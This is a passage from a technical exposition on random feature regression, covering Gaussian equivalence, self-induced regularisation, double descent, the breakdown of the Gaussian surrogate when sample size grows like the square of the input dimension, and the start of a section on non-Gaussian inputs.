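Now let $p$ be much larger than $n$ and $d$, and let $\lambda$ tend to zero. Ridge regression uses the features only through their inner products. For the centred surrogate these are

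$$\tilde z_i\cdot\tilde z_k\approx p\left(\mu_1^2\,\frac{x_i\cdot x_k}{d}+\mu_*^2\,\mathbf 1[i=k]\right),$$

because $W^\top W$ is close to $(p/d)I$ and the noise vectors of two different examples are nearly perpendicular. If $X$ is the matrix with rows $x_i$, the prediction for a new input $x$ becomes

$$x^\top X^\top\big(XX^\top+\delta d\,I\big)^{-1}y,\qquad \delta=\frac{\mu_*^2}{\mu_1^2}.$$

This is the formula for ridge regression on the raw inputs, which minimises

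$$\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\beta\cdot x_i)^2+\delta d\,\|\beta\|^2$$

over vectors $\beta$ of $d$ numbers. If the inputs are rescaled to length about 1, the penalty is simply $\delta$. It is 0.363 for the ReLU and 0.047 for $\operatorname{erf}(t/\sqrt2)$.

The network has no explicit penalty and fits every training label exactly, whereas ridge regression leaves residuals. The output weights fit these residuals using the noise vectors $\xi_i$, one for each training example. A new input has its own noise vector, nearly perpendicular to those of the training examples, so fitting the residuals hardly affects its prediction.

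The fixed-point equations for this $d$-dimensional problem have $\Sigma=\Phi=I$ and, with $\alpha=n/d$, the penalty $\lambda=\delta/\alpha$. Define the effective penalty $s=\lambda(1+V)$. The equation for $V$ becomes

$$\frac{V}{1+V}=\frac{1}{\alpha(1+s)},\qquad\text{while by definition}\qquad \frac{1}{1+V}=\frac{\delta}{\alpha s}.$$

The two left-hand sides add up to 1, which leaves a single equation for $s$:

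$$\alpha=\frac1{1+s}+\frac\delta s .$$

Of the $n$ labels that the network has to fit, the linear part of the features accounts for $d/(1+s)$ and the noise part for $\delta d/s$.

The remaining equations give $R=1/(1+s)$ and $Q=(1+E/\alpha)/(1+s)^2$. Inserting both into $E=1+\tau^2-2R+Q$ and solving for $E$ yields

$$E=\frac{\left(\dfrac{s}{1+s}\right)^2+\tau^2}{1-\dfrac{1}{\alpha(1+s)^2}} .$$

At $\alpha=2$, or two examples per input dimension, the equation for $s$ is $2s^2+(1-\delta)s-\delta=0$. For the ReLU, $s=0.296$, so the model shrinks the true coefficients to $1/1.296=0.77$ times their size. This shrinkage contributes $(0.296/1.296)^2=0.052$ to the numerator of the test error, and the denominator is 0.702. The test error is therefore $0.052/0.702=0.074$ without label noise and $0.302/0.702=0.430$ with noise variance 0.25.

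| Activation | $\delta$ | $s$ | Test error, no noise | Test error, noise variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (least squares on the inputs) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| $\operatorname{erf}(t/\sqrt2)$ | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.464 |
| ReLU | 0.363 | 0.296 | 0.074 | 0.430 |

### The penalty created by the nonlinearity

The more nonlinear activation gives higher test error when the labels are exact and lower test error when they are noisy, as a ridge penalty does. Mei and Montanari call this effect self-induced regularisation. In the extreme case, an activation with no linear part, such as the absolute value, has infinite $\delta$, and the model predicts only the mean.

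Ridge regression has its lowest average error when the penalty matches the ratio of noise to signal, here $\delta=\tau^2$. With noise variance 0.25 the optimum gives an error of 0.425, so the ReLU, at 0.430, is already slightly over-penalised and an explicit penalty would only make it worse. The erf network has too little penalty. Adding $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the objective raises the total to

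$$\delta+\frac{n\lambda}{p\,\mu_1^2},$$

and choosing $\lambda$ so that this equals 0.25 brings the erf network down to 0.425 as well. So does making the first-layer weights three times as long. The activation then saturates more often and $\delta$ rises to 0.244.

The same comparison shows that an explicit penalty helps an infinitely wide network only if the signal-to-noise ratio is below $1/\delta$, which is 2.75 for the ReLU and 21 for erf. Above this threshold, the best wide network fits its noisy training labels almost exactly. Mei and Montanari's formula for the threshold appears to depend on $n/d$, but it simplifies to $1/\delta$ for every $n/d$. The two inequalities in their proposition are reversed, although their discussion of it is correct.

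### Finite width and double descent

Mei and Montanari's result covers every ratio $p/d$ and $n/d$ and every fixed $\lambda>0$. Their formula is a ratio of polynomials in a quantity that solves two coupled equations. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) gives a more compact version. It is written in terms of the eigenvalues of the feature map, which measure how strongly a random feature picks up different functions of the input. Here each of the $d$ linear functions has strength $\mu_1^2/d$, and a very large number of nonlinear functions share a total strength of $\mu_*^2$. As $\lambda$ tends to zero, both formulas reduce to elementary expressions.

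With fewer features than examples, the fixed-point equations are enough. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives $V=(1+V)\,p/n$ and $Q=R+E\,p/n$, and therefore

$$E=\frac{(1-R)+\tau^2}{1-p/n},\qquad 1-R=\frac{s}{1+s},\qquad \frac pd=\frac1{1+s}+\frac\delta s .$$

The quantity $1-R$ is the part of the label that no weighted sum of the $p$ features can predict. It equals the error of the best linear decoder of the input, which was 0.24 for tanh at $p=d$. Least squares amplifies this part by the same factor as label noise.

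With more features than examples, $s$ solves the infinite-width equation, with $n/d$ on the left, and is the same for every $p>n$. Writing $t=d/(1+s)^2$, the formula of Defilippis and colleagues becomes

$$E=\frac{n}{p-n}\left[\left(\Big(\frac s{1+s}\Big)^2+\tau^2\right)\frac{p-t}{n-t}+\frac{s}{(1+s)^2}\right].$$

As $p$ grows, the last term disappears and the rest tends to the infinite-width error. For $n=2d$ and no explicit penalty the two expressions give these test errors:

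| $p/d$ | ReLU, no noise | ReLU, noise 0.25 | erf, no noise | erf, noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 1.233 | 0.720 | 1.054 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 1.396 | 0.390 | 0.890 |
| 2 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 4 | 0.303 | 0.909 | 0.047 | 0.758 |
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.550 | 0.014 | 0.538 |
| Infinite | 0.074 | 0.430 | 0.003 | 0.464 |

As $p$ grows, the test error shows double descent. With noisy labels and $p=d$, the ReLU model has a higher test error than a model that always predicts zero, whose error is 1.25. At $p=n$ the smallest eigenvalue of $Z^\top Z/n$ tends to zero, so the fitted weights become very large. When $p>n$, many weight vectors fit the data, and a vanishing ridge penalty selects the one with the smallest norm.

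The peak appears even without label noise. In linear regression on all $d$ inputs, noiseless labels give zero error once $n \ge d$, so the peak comes entirely from noise. Random features always miss part of a linear target, and the missed part acts like label noise. Mei and Montanari split the error into a variance caused by label noise and a remaining bias, and show that both diverge at $p=n$ and decrease steadily for $p>n$. In their plots, choosing the best ridge penalty $\lambda$ at each width removes the peak, and the error then falls steadily as $p$ grows.

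Their theorem takes the limit of large dimensions first and then lets $\lambda$ tend to zero. They conjecture that exact interpolation, with $\lambda=0$ from the start, has the same limit. The result of Defilippis and colleagues does not require $n$, $p$ and $d$ to grow in proportion. The relative error of their formula is typically of order $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt p$, up to logarithms. Their proof assumes a strong concentration property that many nonlinear features lack, but the formula also matched simulations on real data sets.

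Gerace and colleagues found that for logistic loss the peak sits where the training set becomes linearly separable, which explains why the earlier logistic example peaked well before $p=n$. They also found that orthogonal first-layer weights do better than random ones. The formula for $p<n$ shows why. At $p=d$, orthogonal rows give $WW^\top=I$, so the unpredictable part of the label is $\delta/(1+\delta)=0.27$ for the ReLU, compared with 0.45 for independent random rows. At $n=2d$ without label noise, orthogonal rows reduce the test error from 0.90 to 0.53.

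### Nonlinear targets

Suppose now that the label is $f(u\cdot x)$ plus noise, where $f$ has mean zero, linear coefficient $f_1$ and nonlinear power $f_*^2=\sum_{k\ge2}f_k^2$. Under proportional scaling, the nonlinear part of the label has almost no covariance with the features, as the Hermite expansion showed. In the fixed-point equations it therefore enters only through the variance of the label, exactly as noise does. At infinite width,

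$$E=\frac{f_1^2\left(\dfrac{s}{1+s}\right)^2+f_*^2+\tau^2}{1-\dfrac{1}{\alpha(1+s)^2}} .$$

For example, if the label is the sign of $u\cdot x$, then $f_1^2=0.637$ and $f_*^2=0.363$. An infinitely wide ReLU network with $n=2d$ and no penalty has a test error of 0.565, almost all of it due to the nonlinear part. For this target, more data and more features can reduce the error to 0.363 but no further, however fast $n$ and $p$ grow, because a weighted sum of ReLU features is always a linear function plus an even one, and the sign function is odd.

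Mei and Montanari proved this for targets whose nonlinear part is a random function, such as a quadratic form with random coefficients. They tested fixed targets by simulation, using ReLU features with $d=100$ and $n=300$. One target was the first coordinate $x_1$ with label noise of variance 0.5. The other two had no label noise and instead added a nonlinear part of variance 0.5 to $x_1$ (either $(x_1^2-1)/2$ or $x_1x_2/\sqrt2$). The three test errors were nearly equal at all widths. Mei and Montanari's test error leaves out the noise in the test label, so it is lower than the one above by $\tau^2$.

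The noise analogy also applies to ridge regression on ReLU features at high signal-to-noise ratio. A target with a large nonlinear part has a low effective signal-to-noise ratio, $f_1^2/(f_*^2+\tau^2)$, even when its labels are noiseless. For the sign target this ratio is 1.75, below the ReLU's threshold of 2.75, so an explicit ridge penalty helps.

### Compressed weights, gradient data and weak teachers

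Because $W$ enters the equations only through a few traces, they can show when two networks with different weights perform equally well. *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* uses this to study networks with several random hidden layers, in which each hidden weight keeps only its sign. The calculation applies the linear-plus-noise covariance layer by layer:

$$\Sigma_\ell\approx a_\ell^2\,W_\ell\Sigma_{\ell-1}W_\ell^\top+b_\ell^2I,$$

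where $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ play the roles of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_*$ at that layer's input scale. Gaussian weights and properly scaled random signs lead to the same scalar equations, so they have the same limiting test error. The theorem requires an odd activation and more last-layer features than examples. Its labels also come from the network's own hidden layers with random output weights, so replacing the weights by their signs changes the target as well as the model. The experiments on handwritten digits do not have this limitation. There the labels are fixed, the activation is the ReLU, which the theorem excludes, and the two kinds of weights still had nearly the same accuracy for one to five hidden layers. On a laptop graphics processor, one-bit weights made a network with one hidden layer about four times faster. The output weights must keep full precision.

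Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, ask whether it helps to train on a function's gradient as well as its values. This practice, called Sobolev training, is common in scientific computing. Their model fits the output weights to the values of a single-index target and to its gradient along $k$ random directions. The gradient of the network contains $\sigma'(Wx)$, so they introduce a second surrogate,

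$$\sigma'(Wx)\;\longrightarrow\;\mu_1\mathbf 1+\sqrt2\,\mu_2Wx+\text{noise},$$

whose constants follow from differentiating the Hermite expansion. The coefficient $\mu_2$, which ordinary ridge regression hides inside $\mu_*$, now matters separately. Each example supplies $k+1$ numbers to fit, and the double-descent peak moves away from $p=n$. Gradient data help mainly when the network has few features relative to the data. In a highly overparametrised example, they improved the predicted gradient slightly and made the predicted values worse. The test error also stays random in the limit, because it depends on how well the $k$ directions happen to align with $u$. The derivation combines the replica method with a form of Gaussian equivalence that the paper supports numerically, and its predictions matched simulations at $d=100$.

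The equations can describe quantities other than test error. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, calculated the joint distribution of a classifier's predicted probability and the true probability. Even with an optimally chosen penalty, the mismatch between the two followed a double-descent-like curve as the width grew.

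*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a large model, the student, that learns only from the answers of a smaller model, the teacher. The teacher has $p$ random features and unlimited correctly labelled data, so its only error comes from its limited width. For a linear target and $p$ proportional to $d$, that error is the $s/(1+s)$ found above. Gradient descent trains the infinitely wide student on the teacher's predictions, starting from zero and stopping early. With unlimited training, the student would copy the teacher exactly. Early stopping helps because a wide network learns linear functions much faster than complicated ones, and the teacher's mistakes consist largely of complicated functions.

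Their formulas imply that, when the target has variance 1, the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's. For a ReLU teacher with $p=10d$ and a linear target, the teacher's error is 0.039 and the bound is 0.0015. For any target made of polynomials of a single degree, a suitable stopping time gives the student an error of the same order as this bound. For a linear target and a teacher of width $d^{3/2}$, the teacher's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ and the student's like $1/d$. If the target mixes degrees, its parts can require incompatible stopping times, and the improvement may be smaller. The ReLU results assume Gaussian equivalence for this two-stage training without proving it, although simulations match the formulas closely. For targets of degree 2 or higher, the teacher needs more than $d^2$ features to learn anything substantial, which is far beyond proportional scaling.

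## Features and samples growing like the square of the input dimension

The proofs of Gaussian equivalence assume that $n$, $p$ and $d$ grow in proportion, which leaves the model too few features and examples to learn quadratic functions of the input. There are $d(d+1)/2$ independent quadratic functions, or 1,275 at $d=50$, so learning them takes $n$ and $p$ of order $d^2$. When $n$ and $p$ grow this fast, the surrogate needs an extra term, and even then it gives the right errors only for certain losses and labels.

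### The quadratic part of the covariance

Let $H(x)$ be the vector of the functions $h_2(x_i)$ and $x_ix_{i'}$ that make up the quadratic part of a feature, and $V_2$ the matrix whose rows hold the features' weights on them, so that

$$z=\mu_0\mathbf 1+\mu_1Wx+\mu_2V_2H(x)+\text{parts of degree 3 and higher}.$$

Under proportional scaling, noise can replace the quadratic part because $V_2V_2^\top$, whose entries are $(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$, is close to the identity apart from its spike. With $p=d^2$ there are about twice as many features as quadratic functions, so the rows of $V_2$ must overlap. The cubic weight vectors live in about $d^3/6$ dimensions and remain nearly perpendicular, up to small corrections to the constant and linear terms. The Gaussian surrogate for quadratic scaling is therefore

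$$\tilde z=\mu_0\mathbf 1+\mu_1Wg_1+\mu_2V_2g_2+\mu_{>2}\,\xi,\qquad \mu_{>2}^2=\sum_{k\ge3}\mu_k^2,$$

where $g_1$, $g_2$ and $\xi$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors with $d$, $d(d+1)/2$ and $p$ entries.

The parts of the covariance now differ greatly in size. For the ReLU with $d=50$ and $p=2500$, the all-ones direction has an eigenvalue of about 400. The eigenvalues average 12.5 over the 50 linear directions and 0.16 over the roughly 1,270 quadratic ones. The noise contributes 0.011 in every direction.

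### Ridge regression at any power of the dimension

For ridge regression with squared test error, a Gaussian surrogate works at every polynomial scaling. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, let $n$ and $p$ each grow like any power of $d$, with inputs uniform on a sphere. The model fits polynomials of increasing degree as $n$ and $p$ grow. It learns the part of the target of degree $\ell$ completely once both $n$ and $p$ are much larger than $d^\ell$, and not at all while either is much smaller. If $E(n,p)$ is the test error, then roughly

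$$E(n,p)\approx\max\{E(n,\infty),\,E(\infty,p)\},$$

so the scarcer of the two resources sets the error. The rule breaks down when $n$ and $p$ are comparable, because the double-descent peak at $n=p$ appears at every power of $d$.

When $n$ and $p$ are of order $d^2$, the formulas for proportional scaling carry over. One replaces $d$ by $d^2/2$, $\mu_1$ by $\mu_2$ and $\mu_*$ by $\mu_{>2}$. The model already knows the constant and linear parts of the target, and parts of degree 3 and higher act as label noise. For the ReLU, the penalty that the nonlinearity creates is $\mu_{>2}^2/\mu_2^2=\pi-3\approx0.142$, compared with 0.363 in the linear case. With no explicit penalty and many more features than examples, a purely quadratic target of variance 1 gives these values:

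| $n/d^2$ | Test error without label noise | Added error per unit of noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.527 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.185 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 1.30 |

The noise raises test error most near $n=d^2/2$, where the number of examples equals the number of independent quadratic functions. The resulting peak in test error is higher for activations with a smaller residual. It is separate from the peak at $n=p$ and remains at infinite width. If the residual and the ridge penalty are both small, a network with far fewer features than examples can have lower test error near $n=d^2/2$ than an infinitely wide one.

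The theorem requires an activation with nonzero $\mu_0$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and a nonzero component beyond degree 2. The ReLU meets these conditions, but odd activations do not because they have no quadratic component. The proof also assumes that the quadratic and higher parts of the target have random coefficients, though Hu and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for every fixed target. They state the corresponding theorem for the Gaussian model but omit its proof, which they say follows the same steps. In a simulation at $d=50$ with $p=d^2/2$, the training errors, test errors and singular values of the two models agreed.

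A by-product of the theorem is a way to estimate test error from the training data. In the notation used here, the mean squared training residual divided by

$$\left(\lambda\operatorname{tr}\big[(ZZ^\top+n\lambda I)^{-1}\big]\right)^2$$

converges to the test error on noisy labels. This is generalised cross-validation, a method from the 1970s, and it needs no knowledge of the target or of the degree at which the model is currently learning.

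Other work reaches similar conclusions for the squared loss. *Universality of Kernel Random Matrices and Kernel Regression in the Quadratic Regime* (2024) treats kernel regression, the infinite-width limit, with $n$ of order $d^2$. The formula of Defilippis and colleagues also covers this case. The eigenvalues in the formula then include about $d^2/2$ that correspond to quadratic functions, each equal to $2\mu_2^2/d^2$.

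Hu and colleagues warned in 2024 that the equivalence would generally fail for other losses once $n$ and $p$ grow faster than $d$. In December 2025, Wen and colleagues showed how it fails and what to use instead.

### A fit to all quadratic polynomials

The failure is easiest to see without random features. Take the entries of $H(x)$ as the features, and let the label be $h_2(u\cdot x)$, which is a weighted sum of them. Any weighted sum of quadratic functions corresponds to a symmetric matrix $B$:

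$$\frac{x^\top Bx-\operatorname{tr}B}{\sqrt2}.$$

The label has $B=uu^\top$. Ridge regression on $n=d^2$ examples recovers a shrunken copy of this matrix plus a random error matrix. The error matrix has no preferred direction, so its eigenvalues are all small and its contribution to the prediction is nearly Gaussian. Writing $s=u\cdot x$, the prediction on a new input is approximately

$$a\,\frac{s^2-1}{\sqrt2}+b\,G,$$

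where $G$ is a standard Gaussian independent of $s$. With the penalty that an infinitely wide ReLU network creates, $a\approx0.89$ and $b\approx0.09$. The first term is a shifted chi-squared variable, and it stays that way however large $d$ becomes. If we replace $H(x)$ by a Gaussian vector with the same covariance, the fit has the same $a$ and $b$, but the first term becomes $a$ times a Gaussian.

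The squared test error is $(1-a)^2+b^2\approx0.021$ in both the real and Gaussian problems, but other properties differ. The Gaussian prediction falls below $-0.9$ on 16 percent of inputs, and the real one on fewer than 0.2 percent, because $(s^2-1)/\sqrt2$ never drops below $-0.71$. The prediction and the label have opposite signs on 2.8 percent of inputs in the real problem and 3.3 percent in the Gaussian one.

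Random features produce the same chi-squared term when $p$ is of order $d^2$. Among output weights of length 1, choosing $\theta_j$ proportional to $(w_j\cdot u)^2-1/d$ gives $h_2(u\cdot x)$ a coefficient of about $\mu_2\sqrt{2p}/d$. This coefficient vanishes as $d$ grows if $p$ is proportional to $d$, but stays at about $1.41\,\mu_2$ if $p=d^2$. In the second case each weight is only of order $1/d$, up to logarithms, so the entrywise bound that controlled fitted weights under proportional scaling no longer guarantees a Gaussian projection.

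### Why the squared loss hides the difference

The squared test error of given weights depends only on second moments, so the surrogate, which shares them, gives the same error. In training, by the leave-one-out formula, each example shifts the weights in proportion to the slope of its loss. For the squared loss, that slope is proportional to the difference between the label and the left-out prediction, so the average shift along any feature depends only on covariances. For the logistic loss, the slope is a nonlinear function of the prediction and the label, so the average shift depends on the whole joint distribution, including the chi-squared part.

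In the terms of Yaakoubi and colleagues, ridge regression here has performance universality, meaning that it performs as it would with Gaussian features, but not score universality, since its predictions are not Gaussian. Changing either the training loss or the test loss breaks this match in performance.

Wen and colleagues tested this with ReLU features at $d=50$ and $n/d^2=0.5$, or 1,250 examples, using all four combinations of quadratic and non-quadratic training and test losses. For a single-index target, the Gaussian surrogate matched the errors of the ReLU features only when both losses were quadratic. For a polynomial target with random coefficients and no linear part, it matched them in all four cases.

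Gaussian equivalence holds for the random polynomial target because its quadratic part spreads over all directions. Its matrix $B$ has only small eigenvalues, so even a model that fits it perfectly has nearly Gaussian output. The single-index target concentrates on one direction, and so does the model trained on it.

### The conditional Gaussian surrogate

The repair is to keep the part of the features that depends on $s=u\cdot x$ and make only the rest Gaussian. For a single-index target, the conditional Gaussian surrogate of Wen and colleagues is

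$$z^{\mathrm c}=\mu_0\mathbf 1+\mu_1r_1s+\mu_2r_2\,h_2(s)+\mu_1W(I-uu^\top)g_1+\mu_2V_2(I-qq^\top)g_2+\mu_{>2}\,\xi .$$

Here $r_1$ has entries $w_j\cdot u$, $r_2$ has entries $(w_j\cdot u)^2$, and $q$ is the unit vector of weights for which $h_2(u\cdot x)=q\cdot H(x)$. The label is computed from the same $s$.

| Term | Origin in the real feature |
|---|---|
| $\mu_0\mathbf 1$ | Mean of the activation |
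| $\mu_1r_1s$ | Linear part along $u$, already Gaussian |
| $\mu_2r_2h_2(s)$ | Quadratic part along $u$, kept exactly |
| $\mu_1W(I-uu^\top)g_1$ | Linear part in all other directions |
| $\mu_2V_2(I-qq^\top)g_2$ | All other quadratic functions, made Gaussian |
| $\mu_{>2}\,\xi$ | Cubic and higher parts, replaced by noise |

Only the third term is non-Gaussian, and it adds one extra number per example. The term is negligible in any single feature, accounting for about 0.03 percent of the variance for the ReLU at $d=50$. It still matters because it shifts all $p$ features together along the fixed vector $r_2$, and the output weights can add up these small shifts.

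The fifth term involves an approximation. The remaining quadratic functions include the products of $s$ with the other coordinates, which are uncorrelated with $s$ but not independent of it. Given $s$, each product has variance $s^2$, but the paper's formula for the conditional covariance sets this to 1. This does not affect the result, because there are only $d-1$ such products among roughly $d^2/2$ functions, and the proof shows separately that their contribution vanishes.

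If the label depends on $m$ directions, the surrogate keeps all $m(m+1)/2$ quadratic functions of those directions. If the label has no linear component and its other components are close to Gaussian, the conditional surrogate has nothing to keep and reduces to the ordinary one. The correction can be needed whenever the label depends on some $u\cdot x$, including through a product such as $(u\cdot x)\,g(x)$, with $g$ a pure Hermite polynomial.

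The surrogate remains tractable because, once we fix $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the other features are Gaussian and the comparison inequality used to solve the logistic problem under proportional scaling still applies. The training and test errors then reduce to a minimax problem over a fixed number of scalars, on the order of $m^2$.

### What the theorem covers

Wen and colleagues prove that the random features and the conditional surrogate have the same limiting training error. Their result has the same form as Hu and Lu's inequality between probabilities, with an error of order $d^{-c}$ for some unspecified $c>0$. The conditions are considerably stricter than the simulations suggest is necessary.

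| Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Polynomial activation of fixed degree | ReLU, tanh |
| $\mu_1$ shrinking like $d^{-c'}$ with $0<c'<\frac12$ | Every activation that stays the same as $d$ grows |
| $\mu_0$ and $\mu_2$ not shrinking faster than a power of $1/\log d$ | Odd activations |
| Convex loss with three bounded derivatives | Hinge loss |
| $\lambda$ at least a power of $1/\log d$ | Exact interpolation |
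| Lipschitz dependence of the label on its latent signals, with label noise in classification | Noiseless sign labels |

Some of these conditions come from the proof technique. Wen and colleagues say that assuming the Hermite coefficients decay rapidly can replace the polynomial condition, and that small changes to the proof would allow the squared loss, whose slope is unbounded. The penalty can also shrink like a small power of $1/d$.

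The condition on $\mu_1$ is the most artificial, since it forces the activation to change with the dimension. It reduces the linear eigenvalues of the covariance from order $d$ to order $d^{1-2c'}$. They still diverge, so the model can learn the linear part of the target. The ReLU simulations violate both this condition and the polynomial condition, yet the conditional surrogate describes them well.

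Gaussian equivalence is harder to prove for models that interpolate the training data. Saeed and Montanari have a proof for such models under proportional scaling, but it requires features whose projections have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and a projection that contains $h_2(s)$ has heavier tails.

Equality of test errors requires further conditions. The training loss must have some curvature everywhere in the relevant range, because the ridge penalty is too weak to determine the weights along the directions with large eigenvalues. The logistic loss needs a slight modification to meet this condition. The test loss must be smooth, which excludes the misclassification rate. As under proportional scaling, the surrogate's training error must have a well-defined slope under a small perturbation.

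### The fourth-moment criterion

The proof has to show that the parts of the prediction it replaces are close to Gaussian. For a sum of Hermite terms of a single degree, scaled to variance 1, the theorem of Nualart and Peccati reduces this to checking that the excess kurtosis tends to zero. Nourdin and Peccati later gave a rate by showing that, for any function with slope at most 1, the averages over the variable and over a standard Gaussian differ by at most a constant times the square root of the excess kurtosis.

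For a quadratic form with matrix $B$, the excess kurtosis is

$$\frac{12\operatorname{tr}(B^4)}{(\operatorname{tr}B^2)^2}.$$

This tends to zero exactly when the largest eigenvalue of $B$ becomes negligible compared with the root of the sum of their squares. For the quadratic part of a projection of random features, the matrix is

$$B=\sum_{j=1}^p\theta_j\,w_jw_j^\top .$$

So the fitted weights may not concentrate on any direction except the ones that the surrogate keeps.

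For degree 3 and above, the analogous condition holds automatically if the weights have moderate length and no entry exceeds about $d^{-1/4}$. With $p \sim d^2$ features, a weighted sum cannot produce a function such as $h_3(u\cdot x)$, because the largest possible coefficient is of order $\sqrt{p/d^3}$, which tends to zero.

Wen and colleagues apply the criterion to each degree separately, so contributions of different degrees cannot cancel. A multivariate version of the theorem then gives joint convergence. They impose the same criterion on the label, requiring the fourth moments of its components of degree 2 and higher to approach 3.

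### Two rounds of swapping

The rest of the proof adapts the swapping argument of Hu and Lu, who replaced the examples one at a time in a single round. Wen and colleagues need two rounds, with an intermediate model between them:

1. In the first round, independent noise replaces the parts of degree 3 and higher. The linear and quadratic parts still come from the real input.
2. In the second round, Gaussian variables replace the quadratic functions that do not lie along the label's directions.

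The purpose of the intermediate model is to establish the condition on $B$. Bounding the largest eigenvalue of $B$ requires controlling the fitted weights in every direction of $d$-dimensional space at once, which is hard to do directly for the original features. In the intermediate model, Wen and colleagues use a leave-one-direction-out argument. For a unit vector $v$, they delete the component along $v$ from every input and every first-layer weight vector, refit the model with an added penalty on its largest output weight, and compare the two fits. The refitted weights are computed without any component along $v$, so they cannot be biased towards it, and the comparison limits how biased the original weights can be.

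The large eigenvalues cause a further difficulty that does not arise under proportional scaling with an odd activation. A modest component of $\theta$ along the all-ones direction would shift every prediction by a large amount. Zero weights give a bounded training error, so the growth condition on the loss prevents the optimal weights from producing very large predictions on most examples. This limits their components along the dominant directions.

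### Errors in classification

Under proportional scaling, a trained random feature classifier for binary labels is essentially linear in the input, so its decision boundary is flat. With $d^2$ features, the boundary can be curved. Wen and colleagues trained on labels equal to the sign of $h_2\big((x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2\big)$, with $d=30$ and 2,250 examples. The true boundary consists of two parallel planes, $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2=\pm1$. The conditional surrogate predicted the probability that the network outputs $+1$ at each point along the line $x_1=x_2$, and simulations agreed. The ordinary surrogate cannot describe this boundary because its quadratic Gaussians are not functions of the input.

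The two surrogates also give different predictions for when the model can fit its training set. At $d=50$ and $n=0.45\,d^2$, Wen and colleagues varied the number of features and the strength of the signal in noisy labels generated from a cubic polynomial of $u\cdot x$. In 60 trials per setting, they measured how often some weight vector classified all 1,125 examples correctly. The switch from almost never to almost always followed the conditional surrogate's curve, not the ordinary surrogate's. For purely random labels, there is no direction to keep, so the two surrogates coincide, and the transition occurs at $p/n=0.5$, or about 560 features.

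The double-descent peak of logistic regression lies near this threshold, so an error in the threshold also misplaces the peak. With $d=40$, $n=0.75\,d^2$ and a very small ridge penalty, the training loss fell steadily as features were added, while the test loss rose to a peak and then fell again. The conditional surrogate reproduced both curves, including the low test loss of networks that fit noisy training labels perfectly.

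### How to write the label

Replacing the features with a Gaussian surrogate also requires a surrogate for whatever determines the label, and the same label can be described in several ways. If the label is the sign of $h_2(u\cdot x)$, for example, it can be treated as the sign of a latent signal $f=h_2(u\cdot x)$ or as a more complicated function of the latent signal $f=u\cdot x$. These two descriptions of the same data lead to different Gaussian surrogates.

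Only the second description works under proportional scaling. The first replaces $h_2(u\cdot x)$ with a Gaussian, which makes half of the labels positive instead of the true 32 percent. The second keeps $u\cdot x$ as the signal, so the label frequencies are right, and Hu and Lu's theorem applies.

Under quadratic scaling, neither description of the latent signal $f$ is reliable. Suppose the regression label is $h_2(u\cdot x)$ and the loss is squared. If $f=h_2(u\cdot x)$, the surrogate gives the correct test error, which is 0.021 for a very wide ReLU network at $n=d^2$. If $f=u\cdot x$, the quadratic Gaussians $g_2$ are independent of the label, so the surrogate model can learn nothing about it and has a test error of at least 1. The agreement for squared loss therefore requires the latent signal to be the label itself or its average given the input. For a classifier, that choice again gives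 the latent signal the wrong distribution.

Wen and colleagues remove the ambiguity by breaking the signal into components of a single degree and requiring each to be nearly Gaussian. A target such as $x^\top(uu^\top+B_0)x$, where $B_0$ has only small eigenvalues, splits into $(u\cdot x)^2$ and $x^\top B_0x$. The conditional surrogate keeps the first term exactly and replaces the second with a Gaussian.

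When $n$ and $p$ grow like $d^3$ or faster, the surrogate also has to condition on higher-degree components. Wen and colleagues listed two papers as in preparation, one on that general case and one with the full formulas for the classification examples.

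## Inputs that are not Gaussian

The failures under quadratic scaling occur even when the inputs are Gaussian. Under proportional scaling, the surrogate predicts errors correctly for Gaussian inputs and random weights, but it can fail if the inputs are too far from Gaussian. Frozen layers and many generated images reduce its accuracy only a little. Class structure and irregular input lengths reduce it more, by an amount that depends largely on whether the trained weights pick up the non-Gaussian part of the inputs.

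### A second frozen layer

The simplest non-Gaussian input is the output of another random layer. Let $z_0=x$ and $z_\ell=\sigma(W_\ell z_{\ell-1})$ for layers $\ell=1,\dots,L$ of widths $p_1,\dots,p_L$, where the $W_\ell$ are independent Gaussian matrices whose rows have length close to 1. Training adjusts only the output weights on $z_L$. If $\sigma$ is the sign function, the second layer receives a vector of $\pm1$s, which is far from Gaussian.

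This matters little because, as in the infinite-width limit, the weighted sums $W_2z_1$ are Gaussian over the draw of $W_2$ whatever the vector $z_1$. The inputs affect the next layer only through their lengths and the angles between them. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the kernel over random weights therefore follows a recursion,

$$K_0(x,x')=\frac{x\cdot x'}{d},\qquad K_\ell(x,x')=\mathbb E[\sigma(s)\,\sigma(s')],$$

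where $s$ and $s'$ are Gaussians with mean 0, variances $K_{\ell-1}(x,x)$ and $K_{\ell-1}(x',x')$, and covariance $K_{\ell-1}(x,x')$. For the sign function this is $K_\ell=\frac2\pi\arcsin K_{\ell-1}$. Two inputs with correlation 0.5 have correlation 0.333 after one layer and 0.216 after two.

The surrogate follows a recursion too. Let $r_\ell$ be the variance of the weighted sums that enter layer $\ell$, starting from $r_1=1$, and let $s$ be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $r_\ell$. For an activation with mean zero at that scale,

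$$a_\ell=\frac{\mathbb E[s\,\sigma(s)]}{r_\ell},\qquad b_\ell^2=\mathbb E[\sigma(s)^2]-r_\ell a_\ell^2,\qquad r_{\ell+1}=\mathbb E[\sigma(s)^2],$$

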